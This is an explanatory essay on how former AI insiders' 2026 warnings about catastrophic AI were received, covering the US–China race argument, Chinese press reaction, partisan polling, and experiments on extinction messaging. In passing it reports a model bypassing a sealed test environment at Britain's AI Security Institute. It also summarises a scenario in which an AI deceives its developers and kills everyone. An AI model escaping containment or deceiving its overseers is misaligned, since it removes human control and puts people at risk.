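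A warning is easier to dismiss as marketing when it sounds like something the company would say. If a former researcher says only that AI will soon be powerful enough to end civilisation, that is much like what Amodei has been saying for years. A listener who takes Amodei's version for a sales pitch has little reason to take the researcher's differently, and may suspect that the resignation was part of the marketing. Support from former colleagues can then backfire. When Hubinger agreed with Coxon, a suspicious listener could hear two people from the same company giving the same pitch.

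In his thread, Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, a charge neither company would want in its marketing. He also wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone, which Hubinger readily confirmed. How readers took the warning may have depended partly on which of these messages reached them. The CBS News headline included Hubinger's estimate, which was closer to the company's own message, but left out that someone had resigned from the company.

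## When a warning is read as a move in the contest with China

A listener can believe that a former insider is sincere and has nothing to sell, and still object that the advice would help China. The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* quotes Donald Trump making this objection on 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei's essay on pacing AI development. Trump said that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins".

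### From a warning to a weaker America

The full argument has four steps, and each relies on a premise that can fail. A warning implies that AI development should slow down. A slowdown would let China take the lead. A Chinese lead would leave America weaker. The person who gave the warning must therefore want a weaker America, or at least not mind one.

Not everyone who warns of catastrophe asks for a slowdown. The Right to Warn letter asked for freedom to speak. David Robinson wants AI companies to work like nuclear power stations, which would probably delay some releases but need not stop research. The argument about China applies better to Jacob Coxon, who suggested that a temporary ban on more capable models might be necessary.

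Whether America would keep its lead through a slowdown depends on how long the lead is. If American companies are twelve months ahead and spend six months on safety work while Chinese companies carry on at full speed, America would still be six months ahead. If they are only three months ahead, the same slowdown would put America three months behind. An American slowdown might also slow Chinese companies somewhat. Amodei accuses some of them of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. To the extent that they rely on this, slower American progress would give them less to copy.

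The slowdown also has to be one-sided. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to join. The US and Chinese governments had planned talks on frontier AI risks for that same month, so an agreement was conceivable, but enforcing one would be hard. Inspectors can find a large data centre fairly easily, but they would struggle to tell what the chips inside it are doing. In an undated poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, 74% of American respondents did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI.

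The third step assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI will control it. Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence directly challenges this assumption. A country that builds a system it can't control has not gained a weapon, and building it first would only make the accident happen sooner.

Two people with the same opinion of China can want opposite policies because they disagree about how dangerous AI is. Suppose, for illustration, that racing carries a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 20% chance that China ends up ahead, and that slowing down changes these to 5% and 40%. Slowing down removes 5 points of one risk and adds 20 points of the other, so it is worthwhile if a catastrophe is more than four times as bad as a Chinese lead, and nearly anyone would say that human extinction is. If the chance of catastrophe were instead 0.1% with racing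 and 0.05% with slowing down, and the China figures stayed the same, a catastrophe would have to be more than 400 times as bad, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it is.

The last step infers a motive from an effect. A doctor who tells an injured footballer to miss a match may help the other team, but that isn't the doctor's aim. Most former insiders who want to slow AI development think that not doing so would be worse for everyone, including Americans. Even if the first three steps are correct, they show only that heeding the warning has serious disadvantages, which has no bearing on whether the warning is true.

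### What China itself regulates

CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* describes official Chinese work on AI safety, although people who make the China argument often picture a rival with no interest in it. In September 2024 an official Chinese framework stated that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first. In May 2026 the internet regulator and two ministries named "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, and told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from agents' improper behaviour. China is also drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents.

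Chinese officials have their own reasons to worry. CNA reports that in August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a sealed test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. On 1 September, a senior official at China's internet regulator called for particular vigilance against models that bypass such environments and then attack real systems.

In 2023 Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the regulator finished its rules on generative AI. But these rules govern what companies release and how they supervise it, and the government has meanwhile pushed to put AI into every industry. It has not adopted the pause in building more capable models that some Western safety advocates want. An American pause in training would therefore be one-sided at present, but China already has a rough counterpart to an American requirement to test models before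 release.

### Former insiders disagree about China

Leopold Aschenbrenner believed in the danger but drew almost the opposite conclusion from Coxon's. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, saying he had leaked information. He said he had angered managers with a memo to the board about the company's weak protection against foreign spies, but OpenAI denied that this was why it dismissed him. That June he published "Situational Awareness", a 165-page series of essays.

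He began with trends in computing power and algorithms, which he thought made it plausible that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Large numbers of automated researchers might then compress a decade of progress into a year, and superintelligence would follow. He thought the problem of controlling such systems was unsolved and that failure could be catastrophic. But he also thought superintelligence would give its owner an overwhelming military advantage, so a dictatorship must not build it first. He wanted the companies to guard their secrets far more closely, and expected the government to eventually take over the work.

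Aschenbrenner argued that a long lead would itself make AI safer, because a country two years ahead, unlike one two months ahead, could spend some months on alignment at the most dangerous point and still be ahead. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a person must choose between fearing AI and fearing China. Its weak point is the assumption that the leader will use the lead for safety, which Zarkesh's account of Anthropic gives some reason to doubt.

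Daniel Kokotajlo made that weak point the centre of *AI 2027*, a scenario he and four co-authors published in April 2025. In one of its two endings, the Americans find signs that their best system is deceiving them, but they continue because China is only months behind, and the AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, they slow down, use their lead to build safer systems and survive. Kokotajlo told Reuters in October 2026 that the concern about China is important but not top of mind for most Americans.

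Geoffrey Hinton has treated China as a possible partner. In July 2025 he went to Shanghai and joined Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, in a statement asking governments to agree on limits that each side could verify. Another researcher, the physicist Yao Shunyu, objected to his employer's attitude to China rather than to the danger of its products. According to asiabits' *chinese ai star leaves anthropic over china rhetoric*, he left Anthropic for Google DeepMind after less than a year and said the key reason was the company's description of China as an "adversarial nation".

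An insider's fear of AI is a poor predictor of their view on how to deal with China. Aschenbrenner and Hinton both think superintelligence could be disastrous, but Aschenbrenner wants to beat China while Hinton wants to negotiate with it.

### How the warnings looked from China

Chinese outlets covered Coxon's resignation much as Western ones did. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*, translated the opening of a report from the Global Times, a state-run tabloid. The opening relayed an Axios story about three Anthropic researchers without hostile comment and included their qualification that they saw no imminent high-level threat. 爱范儿's *Anthropic研究员辞职刷屏，4天7位AI大牛警告，AI或灭绝人类？* (2026) quoted several other insiders at length and relayed Coxon's point that he no longer had a reason to talk up Anthropic's value because he had given up his unvested shares.

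One headline added a national angle. *顶尖AI模型训练师离职，炮轰美国科技巨头* (陈, 2026), a short item from the Shanghai outlet The Paper, described Coxon as attacking "American technology giants" for betting with human lives. Both companies he accused are American, but he did not object to their nationality.

China's official response turned hostile after Amodei's essay of 12 September, which called for a slowdown and for tighter controls on selling chips to China. The next day a Global Times editorial called the essay a "Cold War playbook". On 14 September China Daily, another state newspaper, described the calls from Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and compared the plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. A foreign ministry spokesman said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only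 disrupt the global governance of AI.

Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator quoted in the Global Times, saw a contradiction in the essay. The Tribune's *Chinese Media dubs Dario Amodeis call to slowdown AI development as hostile* reports his argument that Amodei admits he will eventually need China's cooperation but wants to widen the American lead by restricting chips and models. This is a fair description, and the policy might well make cooperation harder, but his argument isn't evidence that Amodei's fear is false. Someone who shares Aschenbrenner's view of a long lead would want both the restrictions and the slowdown, because the restrictions would give the US time to slow down.

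Chinese engineers seem to have been sceptical too. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a viral post in which Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, compared Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Comments on Chinese technology forums overwhelmingly supported him, and some dismissed Amodei's talk of major risks as tired alarmism. Zhang thinks Chinese technologists are starting to conclude that American AI companies act purely out of anti-Chinese ideology. She writes that political analysts in Beijing look for commercial and political motives and tend to miss how sincerely many Americans hold these beliefs.

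Liu also wrote that slowing his work would be pointless because other companies would carry on, so he had no choice but to join the "cruel arms race". Coxon attributed much the same reasoning to his colleagues at Anthropic. Liu was thinking mainly of his career and who would own the technology, not of extinction, but engineers in both countries apparently justify their work on the grounds that others would continue without them.

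The evidence on Chinese reception is thin. Nearly all the official criticism concerns Amodei, a serving chief executive with a policy towards China, and very little concerns people who had left. The Global Times's editors chose which experts to quote. Forum comments come from people who chose to post, under censorship that Liu gave as a reason for cutting a thought short. There seems to be no published poll of what the Chinese public thought of the American warnings.

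### Claims about foreign interests and donors

Some critics go further and claim that the safety movement serves somebody else's interests. Trump, who dismissed the warnings as a hoax, blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, but he named nobody, so the claim cannot be checked. Senator Ted Cruz was more specific in a November 2024 letter to the attorney general about European influence on American AI policy. He asked whether the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation based in Britain, should have registered as a foreign agent. The letter concerned lobbying law and an allied country, and it did not show that any government had paid for a warning.

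No public evidence links China's government to the former insiders' warnings. Its newspapers attacked the best-known proposal to slow down, which would be odd if they were secretly supporting the campaign, though they may have objected only to the chip controls and welcomed the rest. Chinese outlets can use an American's resignation to make American companies look reckless. But a country or a newspaper can benefit from a statement it had no part in, as The Paper did with Coxon's.

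The evidence about private donors is much better, because many of them publish what they give. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, has attacked safety groups as the creation of a few billionaires connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Politico reported in 2023 that its grants had helped pay for AI policy fellows working in Congress and federal agencies. Some of the movement's other money does come from abroad, because one donor, Jaan Tallinn, who also invested in Anthropic, is Estonian.

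OpenAI has also looked for hidden donors. In 2025 it subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it, asking among other things whether Musk was funding them. One of them, Encode, said he was not.

Critics are right that donors have given the safety movement staff, offices and access to politicians. This partly explains why a warning reaches an organised audience, but not why a particular researcher believes it. Donors usually fund people who already agree with them, so a grant is weak evidence that the money caused the recipient's opinion. The $20,000 scholarship that Townhall found in Coxon's past is small next to what an AI researcher can earn in a year. Open Philanthropy, part of the same donor network, also granted $30 million in 2017 to OpenAI, which is on the other side of his complaint.

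### What Americans choose when pollsters mention the race

Kokotajlo seems to be right that China is not top of mind for most Americans but matters to many of them. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presents a survey that the AP-NORC research centre conducted in September. About 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). About half said this about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. Republicans put more weight on China than Democrats did.

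Several polls have made respondents choose between caution and speed. The Straits Times reports one by Reuters/Ipsos, which questioned 1,277 adults online until 20 September 2026. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) and a Fox News survey of 1,001 registered voters contain earlier versions. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports the US part of the Politico/Public First poll, which asked about a pause.

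| Poll | Cautious option | Competing option | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Create AI slowly and get it right the first time | Develop it quickly, even with mistakes | 77% to 23% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop it carefully to manage risks to the US | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Ensure that AI is developed safely and responsibly | Stay ahead of the rest of the world | 73% to 23% |
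| Politico/Public First, September 2026 | Pause development to reduce risks | Continue, for significant benefits | 48% to 31% |

Naming China in the question made little visible difference, as the Fox result is close to the Axios one. The size of the sacrifice seems to matter more. Large majorities choose to be careful, which sounds like it requires no sacrifice, but fewer than half choose a pause. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) stated the sacrifice explicitly and still found that a majority of voters in April supported stricter rules, even if China might take the lead.

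Other polls appear to contradict these. One is RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), whose title states its result. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted on 16–18 September 2026, in which Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and also wanted the U.S. to develop it faster than China. Differences in wording can explain most of the apparent conflict.

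When a pollster asks how important American leadership is, respondents don't have to give anything up for it, so someone can call both leadership and safety crucial and then choose safety when forced to pick one. The wording of the options also affects the choice. Hardly anyone wants to reject developing AI "safely and responsibly", so that option probably attracts people who would oppose an actual delay. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) cites a 2024 question in which the "careful, controlled approach" meant keeping dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries. A committed opponent of China could happily have supported that approach, which 75% of both Democrats and Republicans chose.

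The CBS result may also be consistent. If American AI advances by 100 units a year and China's by 60, America can slow to 80 and still advance faster than China. Wanting to slow down and wanting to stay ahead of China's pace conflict only if the safe speed is below 60.

A question's place in a survey can affect the answers as much as its wording. America's New Majority Project asked the same people twice whether they wanted policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. The share saying yes rose substantially, from 19% to 33%, after they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader. Two-thirds still did not choose speed, and some may have changed their answer because being asked again suggested that they should.

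The argument that a slowdown would give away America's lead over China in AI may mean little to many people, because few think that lead exists. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey from June, 12% thought the United States was more advanced in AI, 36% thought China was, 18% thought they were about equal and 33% were not sure. In the same survey, 43% called it extremely or very important for America to be the world's leader in AI, and 22% called it not too important or not at all important.

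Politico's poll asked whether people would accept falling behind other countries for the sake of safety or take risks to stay ahead. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that 53% in both Canada and Britain would accept falling behind. Among Americans who voted for Trump in 2024, nearly half said the United States should not fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. On the separate question about a pause, Trump voters favoured one by only 44% to 40%, while Kamala Harris voters favoured one by 58% to 28%. The Trump voters who want a pause and those who would take risks to stay ahead could be entirely different people, in which case the race with China divides Trump's voters roughly in half.

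## How politicians use the warnings, and whether voters divide by party

Few voters have a settled view of superintelligence, so many may adopt the view of a politician they trust. Political scientists call a position that followers adopt in this way an *elite cue*. John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) gives the standard account, which helps in judging whether Americans are likely to split by party over the dangers of AI.

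### How a shared worry becomes a party question

Zaller divided a change of opinion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. People who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they notice who is speaking and reject what comes from the other side.

Suppose a president dismisses some danger, and consider these invented figures. Among voters who follow politics, 90% hear the dismissal. The president's supporters who hear it accept it 60% of the time and his opponents 5% of the time, so it persuades 54% of attentive supporters and about 5% of attentive opponents. Among voters who don't follow politics, only 20% hear it. Supporters who hear it still accept it 60% of the time, but opponents accept it 40% of the time because they barely notice whose message it is. It therefore persuades 12% of inattentive supporters and 8% of inattentive opponents. The party gap is about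 50 points among voters who follow politics and 4 points among those who don't.

When leaders of both parties agree, attentive voters have no partisan reason to resist their message, and opinion in both parties moves in the same direction. Zaller's main example was the Vietnam War. In 1964, when most leaders in both parties backed the war, support rose with political awareness among both liberals and conservatives. By 1970 the leaders had divided, and the best-informed liberals had turned against the war while the best-informed conservatives still mostly supported it.

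Opinion on climate change also came to divide by party. In the late 1990s, Gallup found that a little under half of both Democrats and Republicans thought the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, compared with about four in ten Republicans.

These histories don't prove that the leaders caused the change, since voters may also pick leaders who already agree with them. *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World* (Slothuus and Bisgaard, 2021) has better evidence. It surveyed the same Danes repeatedly during a period when two parties abruptly reversed their positions on welfare benefits, and the parties' supporters changed their views in the same direction. *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (Barber and Pope, 2019) made use of Donald Trump having taken both sides of many issues. Republicans who read that Trump supported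 a policy became more favourable to it, whether the policy was liberal or conservative.

Voters pay more attention to arguments when the parties' positions are close. In *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013) gave participants stronger and weaker arguments about immigration and oil drilling. Participants who read that the parties were far apart followed their own party even when it had the weaker argument, while those who read that the parties were close generally sided with the stronger argument.

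In Zaller's model, voters whose own party leaders disagree have no partisan reason to reject either side's message. If Trump dismisses a danger and another prominent Republican confirms it, Republicans should differ among themselves depending on whom they follow, and the gap between the parties should stay modest.

Democratic voters could still come to differ from Republican voters on AI danger without much guidance from their own leaders. Berinsky (2007) argued in *Assuming the Costs of War* that many Democrats turned against the Iraq War because George W. Bush supported it, even though Democratic politicians had not united against it. By this logic, Trump's dismissal of AI danger could make Democrats more worried about it.

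### What politicians took from the warnings

On 17 September 2024, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on insiders' views of AI. The witnesses included William Saunders, who had left OpenAI, and Helen Toner, a former member of its board. Saunders said that AI might outperform people at most work within a few years, and that nobody knew how to make sure it would be safe. Senators could have checked another of his claims, that for long periods weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models.

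The subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, took the testimony as support for a plan they had published a year earlier. Under the plan, an independent body would license the developers of powerful models, and people harmed by AI would find it easier to sue. This addressed Saunders's point that companies should not judge their own safety, but not the harder problem he raised. A licensing body needs a test that only a safe system can pass, and according to Saunders nobody knew how to write one. In September 2025 the two senators introduced a bill that came closer to addressing this problem. It would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to a Department of Energy testing programme, which would assess loss of control and other dangers.

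Former insiders also took their warnings to the New York City Council in October 2026. A city can decide which AI systems its agencies buy and use, but it has little say in how a company in San Francisco trains a model, so the council could act on only a small part of what they told it.

#### Sanders, Bannon and Van Hollen

On 15 September 2026, a week after Jacob Coxon's thread, the progressive senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, headlined a forum in Washington called the Pro-Human Assembly. The progressive outlet Common Dreams reports that Sanders complained that the public had "virtually no input into the AI revolution". He said a few of the richest people in the world were making nearly all the decisions, and that their "chief goal" was more wealth and power.

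Sanders's explanation differs from the one the former insiders give. Coxon wrote that his colleagues at Anthropic kept building AI because they thought nobody else would act responsibly, and Zarkesh described founders who are sincerely concerned for the world. The difference affects what a government should do, because heavy taxes or fines might restrain companies that want money, but people who believe they are saving the world from a worse developer may pay the fine and continue.

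Earlier that month Sanders had also proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. Blaze Media reports that Trump rejected the proposal on the grounds that America should lead the AI race. The bill addresses the largest danger in the warnings with the most drastic remedy. Few of the former insiders had asked for so much, and even Coxon had only suggested that a temporary ban might be necessary.

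Bannon had already signed a public statement in October 2025, along with Geoffrey Hinton, calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe and the public supported it. He has also long attacked the technology billionaires around Trump. He and Sanders can share a platform on AI because they distrust many of the same people, whatever they think of the technical arguments.

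On the day of the forum, Chris Van Hollen, a Democratic senator from Maryland, posted a video that cited the insiders' concerns more directly. He said "the people building this technology are concerned about the loss of human control" and asked for mandatory safeguards and testing. He also said that AI should not be a partisan issue, but then accused Trump of an "implicit deal" that gave Silicon Valley investors a free hand on AI in return for their support. If the research by Druckman and colleagues is a guide, that accusation gave Republicans who might have accepted the warning about control a partisan reason to reject it.

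#### Trump's "hoax"

Trump's reply to the warnings dealt mostly with their effect on the race with China. When he called them a "hoax", a word he had used for years about climate change, he also implied that the people giving them knew they were false. Most of the public did not share that view. In the Politico poll, about a quarter of Americans thought AI leaders' warnings were marketing. The charge also doesn't address evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

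His actions sent voters a less consistent cue. According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), he met technology leaders at the White House in late September and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. Soon afterwards he announced a "Super Intelligence Force". Voters who noticed all of this could conclude either that he sees no danger or that he thinks he has dealt with it.

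Other Republicans have disagreed with him for longer. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from Trump's main budget bill, after Bannon and several Republican senators and governors campaigned against the ban. In the weeks before the 2026 elections, some Republican candidates distanced themselves from the administration's approach to AI, particularly its support for data centres, according to iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech report that draws on the Washington Post.

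Democratic leaders have not all taken the same side either. Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in 2025 but had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. American voters have therefore heard messages from party leaders that are closer to the mixed ones Zaller describes than to the clear party split over climate change.

### Where the parties' voters differ

Three large national polls taken in the five weeks after Coxon's thread have results by party. Politico's ran on 13–15 September, and Blaze Media gives the party breakdown. AP-NORC polled 2,140 people on 24–28 September, as Labow reports. Ipsos polled 2,545 people on 9–13 October for ABC News and the Washington Post, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reprints the full ABC release. *Trump and AI* (2026), a smaller online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15–16 September, asked whether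 safety or innovation should come first.

| What respondents said | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | Politico | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| Safety should come before innovation | *Trump and AI* | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| High risk that people lose the ability to decide without AI | ABC | 68% | 55% | 13 |
| Pause AI development | Politico | 58% | 44% | 14 |
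| High risk of human extinction | ABC | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| AI is bad for society | ABC | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Oppose a data centre in their community | ABC | 81% | 58% | 23 |
| Government does too little to regulate AI | ABC | 80% | 54% | 26 |
| High risk of more economic inequality | ABC | 66% | 36% | 30 |

Politico groups people by whether they voted for Kamala Harris or Trump in 2024, not by whether they call themselves Democrats or Republicans, so its figures for the two groups leave out everyone who didn't vote.

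Democrats are more worried in nearly every row, but the gap varies widely by subject. It is widest on inequality and regulation, which the parties disagreed about long before ChatGPT. Even so, a majority of Republicans want more regulation of AI. In the ABC poll, majorities of every partisan group saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, and Labow reports that similar shares of each party thought it very important to keep AI under human control.

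Support for independent safety standards probably also crosses party lines. In a late September Quinnipiac University poll, 86% of adults supported requiring companies to meet such standards even if this slowed AI development, and 9% opposed it. Assuming roughly 30% of adults are Republicans, about seven in ten Republicans would not have opposed the requirement even if every opponent were a Republican.

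On the end of humanity, Politico's September poll had no party gap, while ABC's October poll had a gap of 16 points. Politico offered several levels of risk, and 17% of both Harris and Trump voters chose the highest. The next level, a "significant" risk, drew 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters. Adding the two levels gives 43% and 34%, a better match for ABC's "high risk" because the Democratic figures in the two polls are then about the same. Politico's gap is then 9 points, 7 fewer than ABC's. With several hundred people in each party group, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

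People who are almost certain that AI will wipe out humanity may also be unusual. They probably didn't take that view from either party, since neither party's leadership says anything so bleak. A leader's reassurance could more plausibly move someone at the middle levels, from "significant" to "moderate".

#### What Republicans think of Trump's approach

Voters divide by party most sharply over Trump's own handling of AI. In the ABC poll, 92% of Democrats disapproved of it. Among the roughly 60% of Republicans who identify with his MAGA movement, 80% approved. Among other Republicans, 49% approved and 50% disapproved.

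That works out at about 68% of all Republicans. A month earlier, *Trump and AI* had put Republican approval of his AI policy at only 40%, against 77% for his work as president. Undecided respondents can account for the difference between the two polls, without Republicans having rallied to him in between. In September, 42% of Republicans answered "not sure", while hardly anyone in the ABC results is undecided. Excluding the unsure, 69% of Republicans approved in September, almost the same as in October.

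A large share of Republicans were unsure. On Zaller's account, many of them had probably not yet received a clear message about AI from their own side, so a more consistent campaign by Trump might still move them. Such a campaign could also fail, because voters have little confidence in either party on AI. In AP-NORC's poll, 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans more. The Los Angeles Times adds that only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to deal with it.

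A direct test of Trump's influence would compare MAGA and other Republicans' views of the danger itself, not their views of him. It would also separate people who follow politics from people who don't, since Zaller expects a division to appear first among those who do. The published results don't include either breakdown.

### Whether the division is growing

Polls from before September show smaller gaps. In March, GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cited figures showing that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In February and March, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect on the country. ABC's figures for "bad for society" were 63% and 47%, so the gap seems to have more than doubled, from 7 points to 16.

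Most of that increase comes from the wording. Annenberg let people say that good and bad effects would be equal, and about a third of each party did. Nearly all of ABC's respondents chose a side. Among those who took a side in Annenberg's survey, 78% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans were negative, a gap of about 13 points. The difference between 13 and 16 is too small to be meaningful.

The question about speed offers a stronger hint. At the end of May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, or roughly 77% and 69% of those with an opinion. In late September, AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. Compared with YouGov's figures for people with an opinion, Democrats had barely moved and Republicans were about 15 points lower. Zaller would predict this pattern if Republicans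 had heard Trump argue against slowing down.

The change is probably too large to be chance, but differences between the polls may explain it. YouGov and AP-NORC recruit their respondents differently, and AP-NORC asked about AI "in the U.S.", which may have brought competition with China to mind. YouGov also carried out a September survey for CBS News, and the survey's summary says that views of AI "don't closely follow age or partisanship". YouGov thus found little division both before and after the warnings, though it asked different questions and the September survey came only days after Trump's remarks. Repeating YouGov's May question would be more useful than any comparison between pollsters.

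AP-NORC has repeated one question exactly, about AI's effect on the environment. In 2025, about half of Democrats and a third of Republicans were extremely or very concerned, according to Newsmax's *AP-NORC Poll* (2025). A year later, about two-thirds of Democrats and four in ten Republicans were, according to Boston 25 News' *There's one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*. The gap between the parties grew from roughly 17 points to 27.

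That is evidence of a widening division, but Republicans also became more worried, when a successful cue from Trump should have made them less worried. The environment has also long been a partisan subject, so the widening may reflect environmental politics more than how voters received Coxon's warning.

Americans were about evenly split in April over which party they trusted more on AI. By October they preferred the Democrats by 26% to 19%, though about half still trusted neither. If Democrats come to see AI safety as their issue, Republican politicians may have less reason to share it. The polls are consistent with a moderate gap between the parties' voters that looks larger or smaller depending on the question's wording. They don't rule out that Republicans have begun moving towards Trump's position.

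### The elections of November 2026

Before September, voters who feared extinction had not treated it as a reason to vote one way or the other. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from May and June. 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues, and 2% did both. About 7% of those who expected extinction therefore made AI a top issue, compared with about 5% of everyone else. The belief made little difference to voters' priorities, perhaps because those who held it did not know what a politician could do about it.

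AI mattered in the midterm elections on 3 November, mainly through data centres. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), over half of voters in its exit polls called data centres a major factor in their vote. Large majorities opposed having one in their community. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, had both made data centres central to their campaigns.

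CBS says this opposition benefited Democrats, because most of the people who opposed data centres voted for them. That would happen even if the issue had changed nobody's vote, because Democrats are more likely to oppose data centres. In the ABC poll, 81% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans opposed a local data centre. At those rates, a group of 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans would include about 40 Democratic opponents and 29 Republican ones, so Democrats would make up 58% of the opponents. Most Republicans in the exit poll also opposed a data centre nearby, and they still mostly voted Republican.

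AI also came behind more familiar issues. According to CBS News's summary of the exit polls (2026), voters chose the economy as their most important issue, followed by the state of democracy, though Republicans put immigration second. Most MAGA Republicans said they were voting to support Trump, but most other Republicans said he was not a factor, which suggests he can lead his party's voters only so far on a newer subject like AI.

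None of these results measures how voters responded to the former insiders. People who thought AI would do more harm than good were more likely to oppose data centres, so general fear of AI may have contributed. But people can also object to a data centre because of noise or their electricity bills, without thinking about superintelligence.

Some politicians have nevertheless linked the two subjects. Shortly after Coxon's thread, Common Dreams quoted an advocate who wanted a single pause on "the development of AI models and data center construction". After the elections, Sanders cited the success of local ballot measures against data centres in calling for a national ban, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026). Cato, a libertarian think tank that opposes such a ban, notes that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that they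 ranged from outright bans to zoning and approval rules.

A national ban on new data centres would slow the training of larger models, which is part of what Coxon wanted. Sanders has a practical reason to argue for it this way, since people will vote against a building site even if a forecast about 2030 would never sway their vote. But the voters who passed those measures were deciding where a company could build, and many of them may not object to the same data centre in another state.

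## What experiments on AI risk messages have found

Polls record what people think about the dangers of AI, but they can't show how a warning affects the people who hear it. Someone who read Jacob Coxon's thread may already have been more worried than someone who didn't. A *survey experiment* avoids this problem by randomly assigning respondents different texts to read. Researchers have run only a few on AI risk, and the results seem to conflict. In one experiment, headlines about extinction made readers take that danger more seriously, but in another study, people found extinction the least compelling theme.

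### Whether extinction stories distract from present harms

Critics of extinction warnings often say the warnings distract from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography, and that this suits the companies. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested for this distraction in three experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The first experiment had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

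Hoes and Gilardi had participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in tone. Depending on the experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be.

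The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. One reader in four moving up a whole point, with the others unchanged, would produce an effect of that size. When the third experiment also asked the question on a ten-point scale, ratings rose by 0.31 points, only about half as much relative to the length of the scale. The ten-point result was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses. They had registered 69 in advance, and even if all were false, three or four would likely pass the usual significance test by chance.

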